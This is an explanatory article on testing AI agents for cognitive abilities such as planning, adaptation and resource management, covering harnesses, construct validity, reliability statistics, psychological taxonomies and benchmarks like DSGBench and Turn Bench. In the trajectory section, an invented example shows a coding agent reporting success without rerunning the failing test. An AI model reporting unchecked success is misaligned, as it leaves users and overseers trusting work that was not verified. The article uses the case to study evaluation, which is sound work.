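# Testing AI agents on human cognitive dimensions such as planning, adaptation and resource management

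## What does it mean to test an AI agent on a cognitive dimension?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it takes an action, sees the result and acts again until the task ends. Most tests count the tasks an agent finishes. Some evaluators also want to know which abilities produce those results, and they take the names of those abilities from psychology. Planning means choosing a sequence of future actions to reach a goal. Adaptation means changing strategy within a run in response to feedback or a changed environment. Resource management means acquiring, using and saving limited resources, whether money and stock in the task or the agent's own time and steps. An ability that is scored separately is called a dimension, and a set of these scores is called a cognitive profile.

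Profiles of this kind raise three questions. Where do the dimensions come from, and why were these chosen over others? Does a reader learn anything from separate scores that they couldn't learn from one overall score? And do the names fit, so that a low "planning" score means the model plans badly in roughly the same sense that a person can? Answering any of these requires some vocabulary from measurement theory, most of which psychologists developed long before language models existed.

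### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

A language model alone only produces text. Before it can repair software or run a shop, engineers have to put a harness around it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) counts everything outside the model as harness: the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the way results come back to it, and the rule for trimming the conversation when it grows too long. So a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, points out.

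Liu and Han ran seven models through three coding harnesses and also reran them with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. But with one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below both of the others, and with another model it scored 14 points above one of them. A model's score in one harness therefore can't safely be assumed to hold in another.

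The full record of a run is its trajectory. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write it as

τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

where each *a* is something the agent does, such as a tool call, and each *o* is something it gets back. Trajectories can be long: on TRIP-Bench, a benchmark of extended tasks, they can contain more than 150 tool calls.

An end-to-end benchmark reduces all of this to success or failure. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the agent receives a real problem report from a software project and edits the code. A program then runs the project's tests. The agent passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still do, and its score is the share of tasks it passes. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's runs. This criterion is close to what a user wants, and it doesn't require a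 definition of planning.

An end-to-end grade doesn't show the evaluator where a failed run went wrong. Upreti and colleagues give an invented example in which a coding agent has to fix a failing test. The agent suspects that a comparison should read "<=" instead of "<" and edits the file, but the test then fails for a different reason. The agent edits again, overwrites part of its first edit, restores the original "<", and reports success without rerunning the test. Someone grading each call separately might find every one reasonable, and the end-to-end grade would only record a failure. Upreti and colleagues would score five dimensions from the trajectory and trace the fault to memory (the agent lost track of its own edit), planning (it treated a new error as the old one) and control flow (it stopped without checking). They also expect that agents with equal totals will have different profiles,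 and that those differences will predict different failures in use. The case for profiles depends mainly on these predictions, which they leave for later work to test.

### From an ability to a score

Planning is a construct, meaning an ability that evaluators infer from performance because they can't observe it directly. To measure it, an evaluator defines the construct and picks tasks that ought to require it. The evaluator then computes a metric from each run, such as the number of moves beyond the minimum in a puzzle. One or more metrics make up the score on a dimension, and the dimension scores make up the agent's profile.

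Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, to show the steps that come before a claim about reasoning. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. They also reviewed 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 to see how well authors supported such claims. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were of concepts that researchers disagree about. About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Newer agent benchmarks, which grew out of this field, may do better.

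The later steps also involve judgement. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) group twelve metrics under four dimensions taken from safety engineering rather than psychology. Within the "consistency" dimension, they give equal weight to whether the outcome, path and cost repeat. They describe such choices as subjective, which is fair, and different weights would produce a different profile from the same runs. Showing that two differently named scores measure separate abilities also takes statistical tests on many agents.

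Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct the test is meant to measure. For example, if a model's training data included the GSM8K answers, its high score may reflect recall rather than reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself, whereas a user who wants help with taxes cares whether the system can do mathematics, not whether it does well on one mathematics test. Researchers can partly address this problem by checking whether a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct, and much less with scores on tests of different constructs.

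Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would come out the same if someone repeated it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run one happened to pick. A reported gain of two or three points may thus be noise. (Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for something else, the dependability of the agent and not of the test.)

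A test can also be reliable for one claim and unreliable for another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express reliability as a fraction:

reliability = σ²(signal) / (σ²(signal) + σ²(noise))

The signal here is the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things compared, and the noise is the variation that could reorder them for irrelevant reasons. A reliability of 1 would mean a perfectly repeatable ranking. Across 22 benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. A harness that raised every model's score equally would not change the ranking. Model rankings become less reliable when harnesses suit some models and not others, as Liu and Han found. Adding more tasks of the same kind helps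 little, since even an infinite number would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. The same data can therefore give solid evidence that one agent outscored another but only weak evidence that one model plans better than another.

Task impurity means that any one task draws on several abilities at once. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* (Snyder, Miyake and Hankin, 2015) discusses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a rule such as colour until the feedback turns negative and they have to find a new rule. Psychologists use the test to measure switching between rules, but it also requires learning from feedback, so a poor score could come from difficulty with either. A planning test for language models may also partly measure formatting, because some benchmarks require a specific output format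 that can be hard for a model to produce. Bean and colleagues found this requirement in 21% of benchmarks.

A human baseline is the set of scores that a defined group of people achieves on the same tasks under the same conditions. For example, if half of ordinary adults score above 80 in a shop simulation, an agent that scores 70 is below the human median. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, proposes recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and giving them the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. The system's score on each dimension would be the percentage of those people it outperforms.

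### Two agents run a shop

In a hypothetical example, two agents each run a simulated shop for two periods of equal length. The market is stable in the first period, but prices change suddenly at the start of the second.

| | Earnings, stable market | Earnings after the change | Average | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 900 | 500 | 700 | 56% |
| Agent B | 720 | 680 | 700 | 94% |

Both agents average 700, but only because the two periods count equally. A is ahead by 180 in the stable market, and B is ahead by 180 after the change. If the changed market lasted three quarters of the time, B would average 690 and A only 600. If it lasted one quarter, A would average 800 and B 710. An owner who knows how often prices jump could choose between the agents with some confidence, but not from the 700 average alone.

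So far these figures only describe earnings. Reporting them as "adaptation: A 56, B 94" adds an inference about how B kept its earnings up. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways a system can sustain its performance when its surroundings change. An invariant system carries on as before. A responsive system reacts suitably to what it meets but learns nothing for next time. An adaptive system changes itself and handles the same situation better later on. B could have reached 94% in any of these ways. It may have stocked goods whose prices hardly moved and never altered an order, followed a fixed rule of cost plus 20%, or noticed that its margin had gone, worked out why and switched suppliers. Upreti and colleagues would not call an agent "adaptive" if it just repeats a fixed policy. Rabanser and colleagues compute a ratio of the same form,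 success under disturbance divided by success without it, and classify it as "robustness".

The ratio also favors agents that start low. An agent that earned 100 before the change and 100 after it would keep 100% and score higher than both A and B. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) reported a similar pattern in robot experiments, where one system could lose less from a change in its environment than another and still take longer to finish its tasks there. That study compared each changed run with a continuation in which nothing changed. The shop example has no such control, so A's earnings might have fallen in the second period anyway because its growing record of past orders had begun to crowd out useful information. A second run might also reverse the result.

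Before calling B's behavior adaptation, an evaluator would want repeated runs, a control without the price change, and, most importantly, trajectories in which B's orders or prices shift in a sensible direction after the market does. Another useful check is to tell the agents about the change in advance, as *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) did with command-line agents. Agents that did well in the original environment did not necessarily cope better with a new one, and the rankings reversed even after adjustment for the higher starting point. Disclosing the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance, which suggests that most of the loss came from having to discover the change and revise a strategy midway, rather than from the new environment being harder. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) scores whether an agent can identify what changed separately from how well it ends up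 performing.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Suppose agent A earns 690 in the second period once someone warns it about the price change. It was evidently able to cope with the change but did not do so unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do.

Poor results can come from either. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, imagine a system that is good at matching staff to tasks but leans towards one gender or age group. Its allocations will be poor even though it could produce excellent ones. They argue that the two kinds of trait also need different mathematics. For a capability, more is never worse. A standard model from educational testing gives the chance of success as

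P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and it only climbs from there. With a propensity, too much can hurt as well as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

P ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The product is high only while θ lies between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂. In one of their examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so both miss the better $30 option even if their arithmetic is correct. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone.

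This problem is probably worst in resource management. An agent running a shop that holds on to its cash may be unable to work out a better order, or it may just be cautious, and its earnings look the same in both cases.

Repeated runs show a related gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent that operates ordinary software and is built on GPT-5, a 2025 model. Given ten attempts at each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on only about 36%. The higher figure better reflects what the agent can do, while the lower one better reflects how far a user can rely on it. An evaluator who reports a single "planning" score should state which of these it measures, or how it combines them.

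Burnell and colleagues limit their profile to capabilities and treat propensities as something to measure separately. They say cognitive scores can help explain why a system fails, but the decision to deploy it should be based on end-to-end tests of the actual work.

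## Which accounts of human thinking supply the dimensions?

Evaluators have drawn their dimensions from several branches of psychology. Some started from theories of how people make decisions, some from research on how people control their own behavior, and some from statistical studies of which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Their lists of dimensions can therefore be quite different. Psychologists developed all of this work to explain or compare people, so an ability can be well established in human research and still be a strange thing to score in a language model.

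### Theories of decision-making

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents on six strategy games. In StarCraft II, for example, a player gathers minerals, builds a base and fights an opponent in real time, and in Werewolf the villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. The benchmark scores the agents on five dimensions: strategic planning, real-time decision-making, social reasoning, team collaboration and adaptive learning.

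The dimensions come from three older works. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasts quick, intuitive thinking ("System 1") with slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Tang and colleagues match real-time decision-making to System 1 and strategic planning to System 2. They take social reasoning and team collaboration from *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of how a ship's crew navigates. Sailors take bearings, pass them along and plot them on a chart, so the thinking needed to find the ship's position is spread across several people and their instruments. Adaptive learning comes from a 1962 article by the psychologist Ward Edwards on dynamic decisions, in which a person makes a series of choices while the situation changes, partly because of the earlier choices.

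The theories match the dimensions only loosely. Kahneman's two systems concern how a person reaches an answer, but Tang and colleagues define real-time decision-making by its result, as making effective decisions under time pressure. An agent that reasoned at length before every move could still score well if the reasoning ran fast enough. Hutchins fits even less well, because he argued that a crew and its instruments together can do things that no single navigator can, and a team collaboration score for one agent treats a property of the group as a trait of the individual. Tang and colleagues say only that they drew inspiration from these theories, which is about as much as the connection supports. The theories don't establish that the five dimensions are distinct or that the list is complete.

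The definitions overlap, too. Strategic planning includes making the best use of resources, anticipating what may happen and adapting to a changing environment. Real-time decision-making includes reacting to unpredictable changes, social reasoning includes adjusting one's strategy to other players, and adaptive learning includes changing one's behavior in light of feedback. If an agent in StarCraft II sees an attack coming, stops expanding its economy and builds defenses, its response could count under four of the five definitions. In practice, the choice of games and metrics for each dimension separates the scores. In StarCraft II, for instance, the minerals and gas an agent collects count towards strategic planning.

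### Executive functions

Executive functions are the abilities that direct behavior towards goals, and psychologists long disagreed about whether they were several abilities or one. In 2000, Akira Miyake and colleagues investigated this by giving 137 students nine simple tasks. Three required switching between mental operations, three required updating working memory, and three required holding back an automatic response, such as reading a color word aloud when the task is to name the color of its ink.

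Because of task impurity, no single task could settle the matter. Miyake and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that separates what related tasks share from what is peculiar to each. In its simplest form, the model behind it is

x = λf + e

where x is a person's score on a task, f is the ability that the related tasks share, λ is how strongly this task depends on that ability, and e is everything else, including luck and any other skills the task needs. Nobody observes f directly. Researchers infer it from the way scores on the tasks rise and fall together across people, which is why they call it a latent factor.

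The three latent factors had pairwise correlations between 0.42 and 0.63. These should have been close to 1 if executive function were a single ability, and close to 0 if the three functions had nothing in common. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the functions are correlated but separable, so someone who is good at one tends to be good at the others but can still be clearly better at one.

Planning wasn't among the three, but the students also solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that psychologists had long used to test planning. Their results depended mainly on inhibition, possibly because the right move sometimes takes a disk away from its goal, so the player has to resist a move that looks better. In a widely cited 2013 review, Adele Diamond lists inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility as the core executive functions and treats planning,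 reasoning and problem solving as higher-order functions built from them. If that is right, a low planning score may come from a weakness in any of the core functions, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's taxonomy draws on this research and much other work in psychology and neuroscience. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and regulating one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several basic faculties at once.

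Under executive functions they place six abilities:

- goal setting and maintenance
- planning
- inhibitory control, or suppressing a habitual response in favor of a more suitable one
- cognitive flexibility, or switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking
- conflict resolution, or choosing an action when information or goals contradict each other
- working memory, or manipulating information in service of a goal, as in the intermediate steps of a calculation

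The taxonomy puts planning on the same level as inhibition and working memory, whereas Diamond places it above them. Several other boundaries are also judgement calls. Burnell and colleagues note that psychologists often count attention control as an executive function, and sometimes metacognitive control too, but the taxonomy places both under other faculties. Planning also appears again as a step in problem solving. Because the faculties overlap, even well-made tests of them should produce correlated scores.

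The taxonomy defines abilities by what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, a distinction that goes back to the vision scientist David Marr. This lets researchers compare people and language models without claiming that the two work alike. If one agent finds a delivery route by searching through thousands of options and another adapts a route it has seen before, they get the same planning score as long as the routes are equally good. For the same reason, the taxonomy doesn't split memory into short-term and long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues regard those as mechanisms of the human brain that AI systems may not have, and ask only how much information a system keeps, for how long and how accurately.

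They don't follow this principle everywhere. In their entry on reasoning, they add that automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count, but whether a system is doing that depends on how it works. They also point out that a history quiz stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet, even though its answers may be just as good. Both exceptions are sensible, and they suggest that it's hard to name an ability after a human one without assuming something about the process behind it.

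Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy a starting point and have departed from human psychology in places. They added text perception, for example, because language models take in text directly, while people have to see or touch it. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, for instance, but say researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

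### A contest for new tests

Good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, with one track for each of these five faculties. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Submissions closed on April 16, and the results were due on June 1.

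Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the executive functions prizes. Its co-creator, zxsimon, writes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that a complex game such as chess tests many abilities at once, so a designer should build small games in which the winning strategy clearly depends on the ability being tested. In the "Farm Games", the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that then produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In the "Battle Games", the player has three creatures and must discover which does well against which opponent. In some versions, these matchups reverse mid-game.

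The five people who tried the Battle Games found them trivial, but some leading models struggled with Turn Bench. In one Farm Game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. In a Battle Game, Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, found an ideal matchup on its third turn but kept rechecking worse ones until about turn 13. When the matchups then reversed and it needed to explore, it stopped. zxsimon describes this as a lack of both working memory and flexibility. Both examples are single runs chosen because they are telling, so they don't show how often models fail in these ways.

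zxsimon is frank about the limits of the prize-winning test. The post calls it "weird" to describe language models as having cognitive abilities at all, since the resemblance between human and machine intelligence holds only while both remain black boxes. It also argues that a good evaluation should either closely match the work a model will do or give stable results across a reasonable range of prompts and contexts, and concedes that Turn Bench does neither.

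An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, names GAUGE, Eros GenAI's test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, as one of the four overall winners. The piece also relays complaints from Hacker News users that another overall winner was transparently AI-generated and that the judges failed to notice. The article is thin evidence because it promotes software platforms and doesn't examine that entry's data or method. If the complaints are correct, they are a reason to check the winning tests carefully before using them, but they provide little evidence about the taxonomy itself.

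### Abilities found in test scores

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is based on factor analysis, the family of methods that includes Miyake's. For about a century, researchers gave people large collections of mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. For example, if people who can define many words also tend to know many facts, tests of vocabulary and general knowledge may share a factor of acquired knowledge. The resulting hierarchy of abilities has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow ones such as induction or associative memory below those. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

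The method can find only abilities that somebody thought to test and on which people differ. An ability that every adult had to exactly the same degree would not show up in the correlations, even if an AI system lacked it. The theory also combines the views of Carroll, who accepted a single general ability at the top of the hierarchy, with those of Horn, who did not.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built a scoring scheme for AI on this theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, is a co-author. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The scheme adapts the kinds of tests psychologists give to people and covers ten domains, each worth 10% of an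 overall AGI score.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

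Both models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the models. The storage score stayed at zero because storage requires a system to keep learning new things and retain them. Retrieval, which includes not making facts up, didn't improve either.

Planning and adaptation are both narrow abilities within on-the-spot reasoning, where they share ten points with deduction, induction and theory of mind (working out what others believe or want). GPT-5 could therefore have scored its 7 out of 10 while doing poorly on either one. Hendrycks and colleagues also define adaptation much more narrowly than Tang and colleagues do, as inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on performance. This nearly describes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. An agent could infer such rules perfectly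 and still fail to change its prices when a market shifts.

The total score depends heavily on how the theory divides the mind into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to favor breadth, but three of the ten concern memory, which was GPT-5's weakest area. If those three were averaged into one domain, GPT-5 would get about 65% instead of 57%. Leaving out speed as well would raise it to about 70%. GPT-4 would get about 29% either way, so making both changes would widen the gap between the two models from 30 points to about 41.

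### Disputes over speed and memory

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would measure response speed across all the faculties instead of treating it as one. They agree that speed matters, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, but they point out that it also depends on hardware and network connections. A model could gain points for speed just because its provider bought faster chips.

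*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), published several months before *A Definition of AGI*, raises a broader objection. It accepts that terms such as "reasoning" and "comprehension" remain meaningful for machines, but argues that "working memory" and "processing speed" reveal little about AI systems. On that view, 20 of the 100 points in the AGI score go to domains of doubtful value. The objection is stronger for speed than for working memory, because an agent that loses track of intermediate results will make mistakes.

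Memory also brings out a deeper disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying narrow abilities that people have, and they are wary of broad tasks that it could solve by compensating for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. Consider an agent that retains nothing between sessions but keeps good notes in a file and reads them each morning. The notes would naturally count towards its memory under DeepMind's approach, but under the other they look like a workaround for a storage ability it lacks. A company that wants to hire out the agent would probably prefer DeepMind's approach, while a researcher who wants to predict what happens when the notes grow too long to read has reason to prefer that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

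Burnell and colleagues also cite *A Definition of AGI* among earlier efforts that, in their view, fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The criticism about breadth is partly justified, because the AGI score has no separate domain for metacognition or, apart from theory of mind, for social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues address some of this in advance. They offer a specification of tasks that anyone can check by hand, using the best tests available at the time, rather than a fixed dataset. They also deliberately exclude physical skills and say the score doesn't directly predict economic effects. But they still don't provide the human comparison, which a score defined by reference to a well-educated adult needs.

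In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a set of AI capability indicators for policymakers. It has nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth represents full human equivalence. The OECD placed the AI systems of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The levels are much coarser than a percentage, but each describes in words what a system can do, which may suit policymakers better.

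### Where planning, adaptation and resource management fall

| List | Planning | Adaptation | Resource management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive functions in human psychology | A higher-order function (Diamond) | Closest to cognitive flexibility, or switching | No entry |
| Tang and colleagues | A dimension of its own, strategic planning | A dimension of its own, adaptive learning, and part of strategic planning | Part of strategic planning |
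| Burnell and colleagues | One of six executive functions, and a step in problem solving | No entry by that name; closest to cognitive flexibility and learning | No entry; closest to attention and metacognitive control |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Part of on-the-spot reasoning, as finding a hidden rule | No entry |
| OECD | No scale of its own | No scale of its own | No scale of its own |

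Planning is the best established of the three, although the lists differ on whether it is a basic ability or a product of others. Adaptation appears in most of them, but its meaning ranges from sorting cards by a hidden rule to improving one's play over many games. None of the lists includes resource management as a separate ability. Tang and colleagues' definition of strategic planning comes closest.

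One explanation is that resource management is something tasks demand, and that people meet the demand with abilities that already have other names. Many resource problems are planning problems with a budget. The agent chooses actions a₁ to aₙ to make their total value V as large as possible, on the condition that their costs stay within a limit B:

maximize V(a₁, …, aₙ) subject to c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ B

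If B is large enough, the condition never matters and the problem is ordinary planning. Lowering B makes the problem harder but doesn't obviously require a new ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* makes a similar distinction using arithmetic. Asking for ten simple additions and giving credit only if all ten are right makes a test much harder, but it requires the same quantitative reasoning.

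Turn Bench fits this explanation. The Farm Games are about managing resources, but zxsimon entered them as a test of executive functions. The software awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy after the goal changes, so the score depends on the switch rather than the harvest. The failures also have more specific names. Some models reasoned wrongly at the start, while others noticed the new goal but couldn't abandon what they had already invested in or stick to a new plan.

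The case for treating resource management as an ability is better when the limited resource is the agent's own effort. Psychologists have long studied how students divide their time between material they know, material they nearly know and material that is still too hard. To do this well, students have to judge their own knowledge, which they can't look up as they could a price. Burnell and colleagues include a version of this under metacognitive control, giving the example of a learner who stops studying what they already know well. *TRIAGE* (2026), which evaluates language models under resource constraints, also treats the problem as one of metacognitive control and cites the research on study time. An agent is in a similar position to the student when it decides how many steps or tokens to use on a problem, but mostly not when it decides how much stock to order.

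Resource management could still be an ability even though the human lists omit it, because factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests measure. Better evidence, which none of these lists has, would come from giving many agents a variety of resource problems, such as managing shops, farms and token budgets. If agents' scores on these problems were correlated even after controlling for planning, arithmetic and caution, there would be good reason to score resource management separately.

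## How does an ability become a score in a game?

To test a list of abilities, evaluators need tasks and something to count in them. Many use games because the rules are fixed, software records every move, and one match can require hundreds of decisions. They can also rerun a game with one thing changed, such as a more aggressive opponent. But someone still has to decide which parts of the play count as planning.

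Turning DSGBench's five dimensions into a score requires choosing games, metrics for each game, a common scale and a set of weights, and each choice affects the result. These choices are easy to see because Tang and colleagues publish a formula for nearly every number in the benchmark.

### From five dimensions to six games

Besides StarCraft II and Werewolf, the benchmark includes four other games. In Civilization, players take turns developing a society from ancient times onwards. Street Fighter III is a fast one-on-one fighting game. In Stratego, two players try to capture each other's flag with pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. In Diplomacy, seven European powers negotiate, form alliances and sometimes break them. The benchmark uses a version called Welfare Diplomacy, in which a country earns points each year for having fewer armies and fleets than its territory could support,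 so it benefits from disarming as long as nobody attacks.

| Dimension | Game and setting | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning | StarCraft II, long economic game | Resources collected, share of resources spent, supply in use, technologies researched |
| | Civilization, world map | Growth of the economy and army, new cities, technologies, land settled |
| | Diplomacy | Strategic centers held, welfare points |
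| | Stratego, random placement | Key pieces still alive, total value of pieces |
| Real-time decision-making | StarCraft II, early attack | Actions per minute, effective actions per minute |
| | Street Fighter III, fast-paced | Share of attacks that hit, share of "super moves" that hit, change in health |
| Social reasoning | Diplomacy | Betrayal rate |
| | Werewolf | Share of guesses about other players' roles that are correct |
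| Team collaboration | Diplomacy | Share of the game spent in alliances, total time in alliances |
| | Werewolf | Survival of key roles, success in critical votes |
| Adaptive learning | StarCraft II, Civilization, Street Fighter III and Stratego, in other settings | Win rate, "grounding accuracy" |

The strategic planning score is based on thirteen metrics from four games, and the social reasoning score on only two metrics. One badly chosen metric could therefore distort the social reasoning score much more than the planning score.

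In StarCraft, the harness describes the game in text, and the model picks five actions at a time from a list of 72, such as training a worker or researching better armor. Software carries out the actions, so the model doesn't have to control every unit itself or do the rapid mouse work that makes StarCraft hard for people. The prompt also includes instructions to assess the economy, infer the enemy's strategy and suggest adjustments before choosing, so a model that wouldn't do this unprompted may still plan reasonably well.

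### Two StarCraft formulas

Tang and colleagues work through two of the StarCraft planning metrics as examples. One adds up the minerals and gas that player *i* collects at each time step *t*:

RPMᵢ = Σₜ (mineralsᵢ(t) + gasᵢ(t))

The other concerns supply, which limits how many units a player can have. Each worker or soldier uses some supply, and the player raises the limit by constructing certain buildings. The metric divides the supply in use by the limit, after adding up both over the match:

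SURᵢ = Σₜ usedᵢ(t) / Σₜ limitᵢ(t)

For example, if an agent uses 20 of 40 at one check and 40 of 40 at the next, its rate is 60/80, or 75%.

The formula for the resource metric gives the total the agent collected, although the paper describes the metric as a measure of efficiency. Efficiency would compare that total with what it took to collect it, such as time or workers. An agent that wins in ten minutes can score below one that needs thirty, because the slower agent had longer to mine. A version in an appendix divides the total by the length of the game, which solves that problem, but it is unclear which version produced the results. In both versions, an agent with 20 workers gets the same score as one that needed 40 to collect the same amount in the same time.

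Neither version measures what the agent does with its resources. In one sample game state, about ten minutes into a match, the agent has 5,390 unspent minerals but only one base, 15 workers and three soldiers. The model describes this as a strong economy. An experienced player would probably see a failure to spend, since unspent minerals can't defend a base. The share of resources spent is a separate planning metric, which would lower this agent's score by an amount that depends on the metric's weight.

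High supply use can also be a bad sign. An agent at 100% can't train another unit until it builds more supply, and StarCraft players regard running into the limit as a planning mistake. An agent that uses 30 of 31 supply scores 97%, while one that uses 60 of 80 scores only 75%, even though it has twice as large a force and room for more.

### A common scale

Minerals, percentages and points have different units, so Tang and colleagues convert each metric to a scale from 0 to 1 before combining them:

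S = Σᵢ Wᵢ βᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ (R̄ⱼ − minⱼ) / (maxⱼ − minⱼ)

R̄ⱼ is the agent's average on metric *j* over repeated matches, and minⱼ and maxⱼ are that metric's theoretical minimum and maximum. The weights wⱼ combine metrics into a score for dimension *i*, and the weights Wᵢ combine the dimensions into an overall score. βᵢ is an adjustment factor that can shrink a dimension's contribution.

In an invented example, an agent collects an average of 900 resources per minute and the possible range is 0 to 1,500, so its resource score is 900/1,500, or 0.60. If it also uses 74% of its supply and the two metrics count equally, its combined score is 0.67. If the evaluator had set the maximum at 3,000 instead, the resource score would fall to 0.30 and the combined score to 0.52, although the agent played the same. The right maximum is hard to determine because the most anyone could collect depends on the map and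 the opponent.

### Results for six models

Tang and colleagues tested six models that were in use in 2024, so the scores are out of date. Each model played ten matches in each scenario, against either the game's built-in AI or GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. All six used the same prompts and had no extra training for the games. The "±" figures are standard deviations.

| Model | Planning | Real-time | Social | Team | Adaptive | Overall |
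|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.9 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 22.5 | 64.2 | 56.16 ± 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 40.5 | 83.3 | 34.3 | 52.8 | 54.10 ± 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 51.9 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 26.9 | 68.5 | 53.75 ± 1.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 26.2 | 47.7 | 47.01 ± 3.02 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.5 | 66.4 | 40.8 | 26.3 | 34.4 | 45.11 ± 1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 10.94 ± 0.24 |

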